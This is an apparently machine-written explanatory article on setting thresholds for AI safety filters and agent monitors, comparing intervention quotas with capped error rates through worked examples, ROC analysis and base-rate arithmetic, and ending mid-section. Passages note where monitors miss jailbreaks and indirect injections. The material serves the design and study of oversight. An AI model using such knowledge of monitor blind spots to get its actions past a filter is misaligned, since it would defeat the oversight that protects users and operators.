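# Fixed intervention quotas and fixed error rates for AI safety filters

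## What is a filter's quota, and what is its error rate?

A safety filter is a program that checks users' prompts, an AI model's answers, or an AI agent's actions for harmful material. An agent is a model that works through tools such as email or a web browser. The filter gives each prompt, answer, or action a score, higher for those that look more dangerous, and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. No filter separates harmful from harmless items perfectly, so at any threshold some harmless items score above it and some harmful ones score below it.

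The operator has to choose that threshold, and can do so by fixing either an intervention quota or an error rate. An intervention quota limits how often the filter may intervene, and therefore how much work it creates. For instance, the quota might be 10,000 interventions a day because the review team can read no more than that. A fixed error rate limits how often the filter is wrong on one kind of item, such as stopping at most 1% of harmless items or letting through at most 5% of harmful ones.

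### From a score to an intervention

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a typical filter for agents. The filter reads the transcript of an agent's work and rates how suspicious the latest step is, from 1 to 10. If the rating reaches a threshold, the filter raises a flag, which in deployment ends the run before the action executes.

Other interventions are milder. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists stopping the agent, escalating the request and calling in a human. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first filter that takes little compute and sends flagged conversations to a stronger classifier, so a harmless user who trips the first filter won't necessarily see a refusal. How much of a burden a flag imposes, and on whom, therefore depends on the intervention it triggers.

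A lower threshold makes a filter stricter. The moderation model in *FlexGuard* (2026) produces a risk score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. For scores that look like probabilities, *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* (2025), a page of Google's machine learning course, advises against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when one class is rare, and both are usually true of safety filters.

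Coarse scores limit the choice further. On a ten-point scale, many items share a score, so moving the threshold one step flags or releases all of them together. Suppose 3% of harmless items get the top score. Then, as Pramod and colleagues point out, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of harmless items, so an operator cannot set that filter to flag 1% of them. The treatment of ties also matters. Pramod and colleagues flag a score equal to the threshold, whereas Gao flags only scores above it.

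### The rates, from one table of counts

Suppose a service handles a million items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The scores of harmless items follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful items follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Real scores are messier, but this is a standard textbook model, and readers can check the numbers with a normal distribution table.

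Put the threshold at 2.33. One day's traffic then falls into four groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 750 | 9,990 | 10,740 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 989,010 | 989,260 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the rates come from dividing one of these counts by another:

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | share of all items that the filter flags | 10,740 of 1,000,000, or 1.07% |
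| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless items that the filter flags | 9,990 of 999,000, or 1% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items that the filter does not flag | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |
| Catch rate | share of harmful items that the filter flags | 750 of 1,000, or 75% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 750 of 10,740, or 7% |

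*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for content moderators, defines a filter's two error rates as conditional probabilities. The false-alarm rate is the chance of a flag given that the item is benign, and the miss rate is the chance of no flag given that the item is harmful. Statisticians also call them the type I and type II error rates. The catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate, is often called recall.

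Most confusion about filters comes from mixing up denominators. The filter in the example flags only 1% of harmless items, yet 93% of its flags are false alarms. Both percentages come from the same 9,990 false alarms, divided by all the harmless items in the first case and by all the flags in the second. Harmless items are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber the 750 harmful items in the queue. Someone who hears "a 1% false-alarm rate" and concludes that a flag is 99% likely to be right has mistaken a share of harmless items for a share of flags.

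Flag rate and false-alarm rate are even easier to confuse, because they differ only in whether harmful items count. For the same Anthropic filter, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% "on production traffic", while Anthropic reports 0.05% "on harmless queries". Read literally, the first is a flag rate and the second is a false-alarm rate. In the running example, a flag rate of 0.05% would allow 500 flags a day and catch 30% of the harm, while a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would allow about 885 flags a day and catch 39%.

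A rate also depends on what counts as one item. Agents take many steps in a single task, and a filter may score each step. Gao calculates that if each harmless step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. An operator who promises users a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has to say whether the rate is per step or per task. In the running example, no item is part of a longer task, so the operator doesn't need to make this distinction.

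### Three rules for setting the threshold

The first rule caps the flag rate. The operator ranks the scores of all recent traffic and sets the threshold so that the desired share lies above it, without needing to know which items are harmful. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a paper on toxicity classifiers, holds flag rates this way. To make a classifier flag a share *z* of comments, it sets the threshold at the (1 − *z*) quantile of the classifier's scores.

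With a quota of 10,000 flags a day, the filter in the running example has to flag the top 1% of all scores, which puts the threshold at about 2.35. It then catches 741 harmful items, or 74% of them, and stops 9,259 harmless ones. The quota affects reviewers most directly, because it fixes how many items they have to read. It doesn't directly guarantee anything to anyone else. A better filter would catch more harmful items and stop fewer harmless ones with the same 10,000 flags, while almost all of a worse filter's flags would be mistakes.

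To cap the false-alarm rate, the operator needs a sample of items known to be harmless. The operator ranks their scores and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share lies above it. Pramod and colleagues, for example, choose their threshold from the scores of benign transcripts alone. Gao treats the choice as an optimisation problem, which is to find the threshold *t* that maximises the catch rate while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below α. Since lowering the threshold can only raise both rates, the solution is the lowest threshold that respects the cap. For α = 1%, that threshold is 2.33, which is the one used in the table of counts.

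This cap directly affects harmless users. If the intervention is a block, a 1% cap allows the filter to block, on average, one in a hundred of their legitimate requests. The cap also affects reviewers indirectly, as Hu notes that over-flagging both silences users and overwhelms human review. But the cap by itself does not limit the review queue, which also contains the harmful items the filter catches and grows with traffic.

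The remaining rule caps the miss rate, so the operator needs a sample of items known to be harmful. The cap protects the people who would be harmed, such as employees whose passwords an agent is about to steal. They have no interest in how many harmless requests the filter stops. In the example, a miss rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the harmful mean, at about 1.36, which is well inside the range of ordinary harmless scores.

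| Rule | Threshold | Flags a day | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 flags | 2.35 | 10,000 | 741 | 9,259 | 7.4% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 2.33 | 10,740 | 750 | 9,990 | 7.0% |
| Miss rate of 5% | 1.36 | about 88,550 | 950 | about 87,600 | 1.1% |

The quota and the false-alarm cap give almost the same results, but the miss cap gives very different ones. It catches 200 more harmful items than the false-alarm cap does and raises about 77,600 more false alarms. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the quota of 10,000 takes about 21 eight-hour shifts a day, and the miss cap takes about 185. An operator with a small team could still adopt the miss cap if an inexpensive automatic check screened the flags first, but not if a person had to review every flag.

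### The trade-off curve

All three rules choose a point on the same curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a filter's catch rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it is so low that the filter flags everything. According to Google's *Classification*, from the same course, a filter that guesses at random traces the diagonal between those corners, and a perfect filter reaches the top left corner, where it catches all harm with no false alarms.

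For two normal distributions of equal spread the curve has an exact formula, which Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, derive in a few lines. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. With means three standard deviations apart,

catch rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + 3).

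For a false-alarm rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding 3 gives 0.67, and 75% of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.67. The same steps give the other rows. The last column divides the additional false alarms by the additional harmful items flagged, both relative to the row above. The top row is compared with a filter that flags nothing.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Flags a day | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra harmful item caught |
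|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 1,463 | 32% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 66% | 5,659 | 12% | 20 |
| 1% | 75% | 10,740 | 7% | 58 |
| 2% | 83% | 20,808 | 4% | 130 |
| 5% | 91% | 50,862 | 1.8% | 360 |
| 10% | 96% | 100,857 | 0.9% | 1,100 |

The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Nearly half the harm scores so high that the filter can catch it with fewer than 1,000 false alarms a day. The last few per cent scores much like ordinary traffic, so each further catch brings hundreds of false alarms, then more than a thousand.

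On the ROC plot, a cap on false alarms is a vertical line and a cap on misses is a horizontal one. The chosen threshold is the point where the line meets the curve. A quota is a tilted line, because each harmful item the filter catches leaves room for one fewer false alarm. Drawing that line requires the base rate, which the ROC curve doesn't show. Each axis is a share within one class, so the plot alone gives neither the number of flags nor their precision.

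The area under the curve (AUROC), a popular one-number summary, leaves out even more. It equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one. In the running example the area is high, at Φ(3/√2), or 98.3%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the filter misses a quarter of harmful items and 93% of its flags are wrong. An operator deploys one threshold and, as Gao puts it, "does not deploy an AUROC".

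There is a way of choosing a point without any cap, which is to put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total. Hu writes the expected cost per item as

*R* = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the base rate and λ says how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Few operators would care to name λ in public. Their caps imply a value for it all the same. In the running example the threshold of the 1% false-alarm cap minimises *R* only if one missed item is as bad as about 84 false alarms, and the threshold of the 5% miss cap only if it is as bad as about 1,540. Whether 84 is too low depends on the harm. For a rude comment it looks generous, and for help with a biological weapon even 1,540 may be far too small.

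## When do the two rules choose the same threshold?

For one filter and one stream of traffic, a quota and a false-alarm cap are two ways of writing down the same threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, write the flag rate as a weighted average of two other rates. With π for the base rate,

flag rate = π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates on the right, so it raises the flag rate too. If no two items share a score, each flag rate corresponds to one threshold, which has one false-alarm rate and one miss rate. In the running example, an operator who sets a quota of 10,000 flags a day also sets a false-alarm rate of 0.93% and a miss rate of 26%, perhaps without calculating them. Likewise, a 1% false-alarm cap sets a quota of 10,740 flags a day. The rules differ only in whether the operator keeps the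 number of flags or an error rate fixed when conditions change.

When harm is this rare, a quota is almost the same as a cap on the false-alarm rate for any filter. At most 1,000 of the 10,000 flags can be correct, so at least 9,000 are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate must be between 0.90% and 1.00%. The quota puts no such limits on the miss rate, which depends on how good the filter is.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the equation of the quota's tilted line on the ROC plot. Their quota comes from a workforce that can handle *K* cases. With fewer cases some staff sit idle, and with more some cases go unattended. The best the operator can do is maximise the catch rate subject to

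catch rate × harmful items + false-alarm rate × harmless items ≤ *K*.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A false-alarm rate of 1% does not determine which items the filter should flag. Flagging 1% of all traffic at random would satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of the harm. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson worked out which rule catches the most by fixing the rate of one error and making the other as rare as possible. They compared the two errors to a court convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They wrote that mathematics can only show how to control and minimise the risks, and that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

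The solution uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an item is among harmful traffic than among harmless traffic:

*L*(*x*) = *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*),

where *p*₁ is the probability density of item *x* among harmful items and *p*₀ its density among harmless ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that, among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, none catches more harm than the rule that flags every item with *L*(*x*) above a constant *k*. The permitted false-alarm rate determines *k*.

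The proof compares this rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Apart from the items that both rules flag, there is one group that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags and a second that only the rival flags. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, both groups contain the same share, *d*, of all harmless items. Every item in the first group has a ratio above *k*, so that group contains a share of all harmful items greater than *k* × *d*. Every item in the second group has a ratio of *k* or less, so its share is at most *k* × *d*. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful items as the rival.

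In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score *s* is e^(3*s* − 4.5), which rises with *s*, so a threshold on the score already follows the lemma. Suppose the operator stops flagging scores between 2.33 and 2.50, which releases about 3,790 harmless items, and instead flags scores between 1.50 and 1.53, which blocks about as many. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, but the filter now misses 58 harmful items that it used to catch and catches 4 that it used to miss.

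The lemma assumes that the operator knows both distributions exactly. An operator who has only samples from them must do further work to guarantee a false-alarm rate. The lemma also assumes a single distribution of harm. Neyman and Pearson point out that the best rule against one alternative may not be the best against another. A ranking that is ideal for catching malware requests may be poor for catching stolen passwords, and an operator who wants one ranking for both has to decide how much of each to expect.

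### The best ranking under a quota

Under a quota every flag uses up the same capacity, whether it is right or wrong. The operator should therefore spend flags on the items most likely to be harmful. By Bayes' rule, an item's probability of harm is

*p*(*x*) = π*L*(*x*) / (π*L*(*x*) + 1 − π),

which rises with *L*(*x*). Ranking by probability of harm and ranking by likelihood ratio thus put items in the same order. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that the rule with the highest catch rate under a capped flag rate is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. In their proof the quota takes the place of the lemma's limit on false alarms. An operator with an ideal score can therefore switch between the rules by moving the threshold, without retraining the filter.

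### The costs behind a threshold

The same ranking also minimises cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule by comparing the expected cost of each decision. Passing an item risks a miss, and flagging it risks a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, flagging is cheaper when *p* × λ exceeds 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + λ).

A filter can therefore be right to flag an item that is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Correct decisions may also have costs, but Elkan shows that the costs of all four outcomes reduce to one number, the probability at which to act. This assumes that all false alarms are equally bad and all misses are equally bad, which is a strong assumption for a filter that covers both insults and bomb-making.

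The 1% false-alarm cap implies a λ of about 84, meaning that one miss is as bad as 84 false alarms. Before scoring, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 999. At the cap's threshold of 2.33, the likelihood ratio is 11.9, which raises the odds to 11.9 to 999, or about 1 to 84. Flagging an item with that score is therefore worthwhile only if λ is at least 84.

| Rule | Threshold | Likelihood ratio at threshold | Chance of harm at threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss |
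|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 flags | 2.35 | 13.0 | 1.3% | 77 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 2.33 | 11.9 | 1.2% | 84 |
| Miss rate of 5% | 1.36 | 0.65 | 0.065% | 1,540 |

The chance that an item at the threshold is harmful is much lower than the precision (7% for the false-alarm cap), because precision averages over all flagged items, including those with very high scores. The miss cap even flags some items whose scores are more typical of harmless traffic than harmful traffic. These ratios hold only while the base rate stays at 0.1%.

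A classifier that minimises its number of mistakes gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so it flags only items that are more likely harmful than not. In the running example, that puts the threshold at 3.80, where the filter raises about 283 flags a day and catches 21% of the harm. Fraiman and Fraiman found a worse case in credit card data from Taiwan, which they resampled so that 2% of clients default. Scaled to 10,000 clients, their results imply that a bank able to review 600 would find about 60 of the 200 defaulters with a random forest adapted to that quota, but fewer than one with the same method's ordinary decision rule. They also show that every quota matches the mistake-minimising rule for some other base rate. For the quota of 10,000 in the running example, that base rate is about one harmful item in 14.

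The cost rule needs calibrated scores, whereas a quota needs only scores that rank items correctly. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the items it scores at 0.10 are positive. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the best threshold for a calibrated model equals the relative cost of a false alarm. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. To show how much this can matter, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues averaged the losses of a naive Bayes model and a decision tree over a range of cost ratios, setting the threshold either by score, as if scores were probabilities, or by flag rate. Switching from scores to flag rates cut the naive Bayes model's average loss from 0.328 to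 0.188 but raised the decision tree's slightly, from 0.231 to 0.248.

### Classifiers that may abstain

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer has reached a parallel result. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of limiting such a classifier. A bounded-improvement model caps errors. It might have to be at least 95% accurate on the items it answers, and then answer as many as possible. A bounded-coverage model caps abstentions instead. It might have to answer at least 90% of items, and then be as accurate as possible on those.

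*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both problems have optimal solutions of the same form, as does the problem where each abstention carries a fixed penalty. In each case, the classifier answers when its expected loss on an item is below a threshold and abstains when the loss is above it. The proof assumes that the operator knows the joint distribution of items and labels and that an optimal solution exists. If many items have an expected loss exactly at the threshold, the classifier may have to answer a random fraction of them.

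*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes. The best classifier abstains on items whose probability of being positive is near one half. When the abstention rate is capped, this classifier matches the best one under a fixed penalty for each abstention, unless many items fall exactly at the threshold. In practice, a known penalty gives the threshold directly, while under a cap the operator has to estimate the threshold from data.

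A safety filter fits this framework if its only answer is "harmless" and it sends everything else to review. The result of Franc and colleagues holds for any fixed classifier, including this one, and a cap on its abstentions is an intervention quota. But their cap on errors limits the share of passed items that are harmful, not the miss rate. With 10,000 flags in the running example, that share is 259 out of 990,000, or 0.026%, while the miss rate is 26%. If the filter flagged nothing, the share would still be only 0.1%, even though the filter would miss every harmful item.

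### What breaks the match

The simplest case in which the one-to-one match fails is when scores are coarse. Suppose the filter in the running example rounds its scores to whole numbers. Flagging scores of 3 and above gives 6,895 flags a day, and flagging 2 and above gives 67,674. No threshold gives a number in between, so quotas of 10,000 and 60,000 lead to the same threshold. Provost and Fawcett solve this by choosing randomly between two neighbouring thresholds for each item, with weighted probabilities. Flagging every item that scores 3 or above and about 5% of those that score 2 would fill the quota of 10,000 and catch 704 harmful items, compared with 741 for the unrounded scores. However, identical requests can then get different treatment.

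Even if a score ranks items badly, each quota still has its own false-alarm rate, but neither rule catches as much harm as it could. Which filter is better may also depend on how many items the operator flags. Provost and Fawcett imagine two filters ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. The first identifies 20 positives, puts them at the top and orders the rest at random. The second identifies 20 negatives, puts them at the bottom and orders the rest at random. With 20 flags, the first catches 20 positives and the second about 12. They tie at 50 flags, and with 80 the second catches all 50 positives and the first about 42. Fraiman and Fraiman add that a model tuned for overall accuracy may order items poorly around a quota's cutoff. On the credit card data, a nearest-neighbour classifier caught more defaults when they tuned it for the quota, and the gain was largest when defaults were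 rarest.

The period over which the operator counts flags also matters. If the operator enforces a quota of 10,000 flags a day hour by hour, the filter must flag 417 items each hour. Suppose 80,000 items arrive in a busy hour and 10,000 in a quiet one, with the same share of harm. The filter then needs a threshold of 2.61 in the busy hour and 1.74 in the quiet one. The false-alarm rate is 0.46% in the busy hour and 4.1% in the quiet one, and the thresholds imply that a miss is as bad as 36 false alarms in the first and 485 in the second. Over the two hours the filter catches 61 of 90 harmful items, while a single threshold with the same total number of flags would catch 66. Quotas per reviewer have the same effect. If two reviewers may each receive 5,000 flags a day, but one covers a tenth of the traffic and the other covers the rest, the filter flags the top 5% of items for the first reviewer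 and the top 0.56% for the second.

An operator who sets an error rate may not have enough reviewers to check every flag. Fraiman and Fraiman assume that an overloaded team checks a random selection of the flags, which cuts the effective catch rate in proportion. In the running example, the 5% miss cap produces about 88,550 flags. If reviewers can read only 10,000 of these, chosen at random, and the rest go through, they find about 107 harmful items. They would find 741, the same as under the quota, if they read the highest-scoring flags first.

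Finally, the match assumes that the traffic stays the same whichever rule the operator picks. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) studies people who know the rule and decide whether to comply with it. In its basic model, the best rule is still a single threshold, with or without a quota on favourable decisions, but it can reward people whose signals look less compliant. A designer who cares only about accuracy may gain from this, because discouraging compliance can make the population easier to classify. Penn and Patty show that other objectives, such as a minimum precision, rule out these reversed thresholds.

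## What does each rule assume about how common harm is?

A quota and a false-alarm cap that give the same threshold one month can give very different ones the next if the share of harmful traffic changes. The flag rate is an average of the catch rate, weighted by the base rate π, and the false-alarm rate, weighted by 1 − π. Subtracting the false-alarm rate gives

flag rate − false-alarm rate = π × (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

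The right-hand side cannot exceed the base rate. In the running example, with a 1% false-alarm cap, it is 0.1% × 74%, or 0.074 percentage points, so the flag rate is 1.074%.

The two rates are this close only when harm is rare relative to the false-alarm rate, not just rare overall. Under a 0.05% cap, the same 1,000 harmful items a day raise the flag rate to 0.089%, 77% above the false-alarm rate. Under the 1% cap, the flag rate reaches double the false-alarm rate once about 1.35% of traffic is harmful.

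### When harm becomes common

Suppose a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) spreads online, and harmful items rise from 1,000 to 20,000 out of the million a day, which makes the base rate 2%. The scores of harmful items and of harmless items are each distributed as before.

The false-alarm cap leaves the threshold at 2.33. The filter still catches 75% of harmful items, now about 15,000 a day, and stops 9,800 harmless ones. Flags rise to about 24,800 and precision to 60%. The quota keeps flags at 10,000 by raising the threshold to 3.11. The filter then catches about 9,100 harmful items, or 45%, and stops about 900 harmless ones. Under this quota, even a perfect filter could catch only half of the harmful items, because there are 20,000 of them and only 10,000 flags.

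| Harmful items a day | Flags under the 1% false-alarm cap | Catch rate under the cap | Catch rate under the quota | Catch rate of a perfect filter under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,007 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10,740 | 75% | 74% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 13,700 | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 17,400 | 75% | 63% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 24,800 | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 47,000 | 75% | 20% | 20% |

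In the bottom row, the filter is already almost as good as a perfect one. An operator in that position would gain almost nothing by paying for a better filter, and would have to pay for more reviewing to improve its results.

Under the false-alarm cap, the catch rate stays the same as harm becomes more common, but the number of harmful items that get through rises from 250 a day to about 5,000. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, study the same effect with two tests for latent tuberculosis, one that detects 81% of infections and one that detects 88%. Among a million people, the second test finds 70 more infections than the first if 0.1% of them are infected, and 1,400 more if 2% are.

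Each threshold also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that ratio changes because the odds of harm before scoring are now 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 999. Under the false-alarm cap, a miss now counts as about 4 false alarms, down from 84. Under the quota, whose threshold of 3.11 has a likelihood ratio of about 127, a miss counts as 0.4 of a false alarm. An operator who keeps the quota acts as though stopping a harmless request were more than twice as bad as letting a harmful one through.

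### When harm nearly disappears

If harm falls to 10 items a day, both rules put the threshold at about 2.33 and flag about 10,000 items, of which seven or eight are harmful. A reviewer has to read about 1,300 flagged items to find one harmful one. Both thresholds now imply that a miss is as bad as about 8,400 false alarms, a ratio the operator never chose.

An operator who did choose a price, and kept it, would move the threshold in the opposite direction from the quota:

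| Harmful items a day | Threshold under the quota | Threshold under the 1% false-alarm cap | Threshold if one miss is always as bad as 84 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 20,000 | 3.11 | 2.33 | 1.32 |

With a fixed trade-off between false alarms and missed harm, the filter would flag only 58 items a day when harm is very rare, and catch two of the ten harmful ones. When harm is common, it would flag about 110,000 and catch 95%. Each flag is more likely to be right when harm is more common, so the filter should flag more. A quota makes the filter more lenient when leniency does the most damage, and the false-alarm cap doesn't adjust to how common harm is.

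A rule that does not depend on the base rate is useful when nobody knows that rate. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, prove that the best rule under a capped error rate does not depend on how common each class is, provided each class keeps its distribution. They illustrate this with two normal distributions, centred on 0 and 2. The rule that minimises mistakes has its threshold at 1 when the classes are equally common. If the upper class becomes twice as common as the lower one, that threshold falls to 0.65, and the error rate on the lower class rises from 16% to 26%. A rule that caps this error at 5% has its threshold at 1.65 in both cases.

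The application is Chinese social media, where censors delete an unknown share of posts about strikes. Ordinary classifiers, trained on the remaining posts, missed between 67% and 100% of the strike posts. The same methods missed between 15% and 20% with a 20% cap on misses. However, the theorem assumes that censors delete strike posts at random. If they delete the most inflammatory posts first, the remaining posts are no longer representative, and a cap that holds for them may fail on the full set.

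### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security faced the problem of rare harm long before AI filters did. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson asked how few false alarms an intrusion detection program must raise for its alarms to be worth reading. Axelsson imagines a site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The site's computers log a million records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

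Bayes' rule then gives the precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate:

precision = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

If the program catches every harmful record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it flags about one harmless record for every two harmful ones, so precision is about two-thirds. At a more realistic catch rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even when the program catches every harmful record. These figures are correct, although the earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), misprints the two-thirds as "0.66%".

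In the 2% case, Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. One officer could perhaps read that many, and this would meet a quota of about 100 alarms. But at most two of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that by then nobody would care when one went off. The arithmetic can't establish this prediction about people's behavior. Axelsson supported it with studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, but had none from computer security.

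The requirement of about 1 in 100,000 also depends on the assumed base rate. Solving the precision formula for the false-alarm rate gives

false-alarm rate = catch rate × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision.

To catch 70% of intrusions and have half its alarms be correct, the program needs a false-alarm rate of 1.4 in 100,000. If intrusions were ten times as common, it could raise ten times as many false alarms and half its alarms would still be correct. Axelsson admits that the base rate is subjective and needs measuring. In the running example, harm is 50 times as common as intrusions are in Axelsson's, and half the flags are correct at a threshold of 3.39. At that threshold, the filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.035%, raises about 700 flags a day and catches 35% of the harm.

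Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At those rates, roughly one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would be correct. A few detectors came close to meeting the requirement, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson had some doubts about that result because the background traffic seems to have varied little between training and testing, which would make the false-alarm rates look lower than they should.

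Some conversations an AI company wants to detect are more common than Axelsson's intrusions, but still very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to its chatbot contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the filter in the running example were used to detect such messages with a 1% false-alarm rate, its precision would be 3.6% for suicidal thoughts and 0.7% for psychosis or mania. OpenAI makes the same comparison with tests for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of cases.

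These base rates change a good deal depending on whether one counts users or messages. Over a week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of users, seven times the share of messages that contain them. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce as many false alarms as there are messages in the psychosis and mania category. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

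### What each rule takes for granted

An operator who fixes a quota assumes that the amount of harm is known and stable. If the number of harmful items rises from 1,000 to 20,000, a quota that was more than enough becomes far too small, and the operator cannot see the change in the daily flag count because the quota keeps it fixed.

The base rate of harm can change even when users behave the same way. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines seven models' answers to 6,000 prompts, 53% of which are labeled malicious. Only 1,535 of the 41,944 answers (3.7%) were harmful, so a filter on the answers would face a much lower base rate than a filter on the prompts. The Gemma family had the highest rate of harmful answers, at 5.55% on average, and all seven models gave harmful answers to only 18 prompts. If an operator set a quota of 3.7% of answers,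 a perfect filter could catch every harmful answer at the seven-model average rate, but only about two-thirds of them after a switch to the Gemma models. The prompts come from a research collection, so these percentages don't indicate the rates in ordinary traffic, but a change of model could shift the base rate there too.

A false-alarm cap works as intended only if every flagged item can be handled. In the running example with 20,000 harmful items, the filter flags 24,800 items a day. A team that can read only 10,000 of them does best to start with the highest scores, but it is then in effect running a quota. If the filter blocks flagged items automatically, review capacity is not a limit and the cap works as intended.

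A miss cap needs this capacity and a set of harmful test cases that resemble real harm. For example, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which uses a language model as the filter, measures the miss rate on a labelled sample. That rate doesn't depend on how common harm is, but it does depend on the mix of attacks, so the method must assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the filter will face.

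Which filter looks better can depend on that mix. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a production guardrail with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At similar false-alarm rates (3.0% and 3.7%, respectively), the guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful requests and the probe caught 64.7%. However, the probe was ahead by 30.6 percentage points on jailbreaks and by 25.7 points on indirect injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). A third filter, ProtectAI Guard v2, caught 8% of indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. A single miss rate for any of these filters therefore mostly reflects which attacks were in the test set.

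Test sets may also differ from real traffic by design. OpenAI picks conversations that are likely to make its models fail, because easy ones would leave no room to measure improvement, and says the resulting error rates do not represent production traffic. The DARPA evaluation that Axelsson discusses was biased in the opposite direction, because the detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them.

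### When error rates survive a change in the base rate

The running example assumed that the numbers of harmful and harmless items changed while each group kept its score distribution. Statisticians call this label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that a fixed classifier keeps its error rates under label shift. A filter's score depends on the item, not on its true label. If the items in each group look the same as before, the filter gives them the same spread of scores, so it catches the same share of harmful items and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones.

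Under label shift an operator can even work out the new base rate without labelling anything. For two classes, solving the flag-rate formula for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

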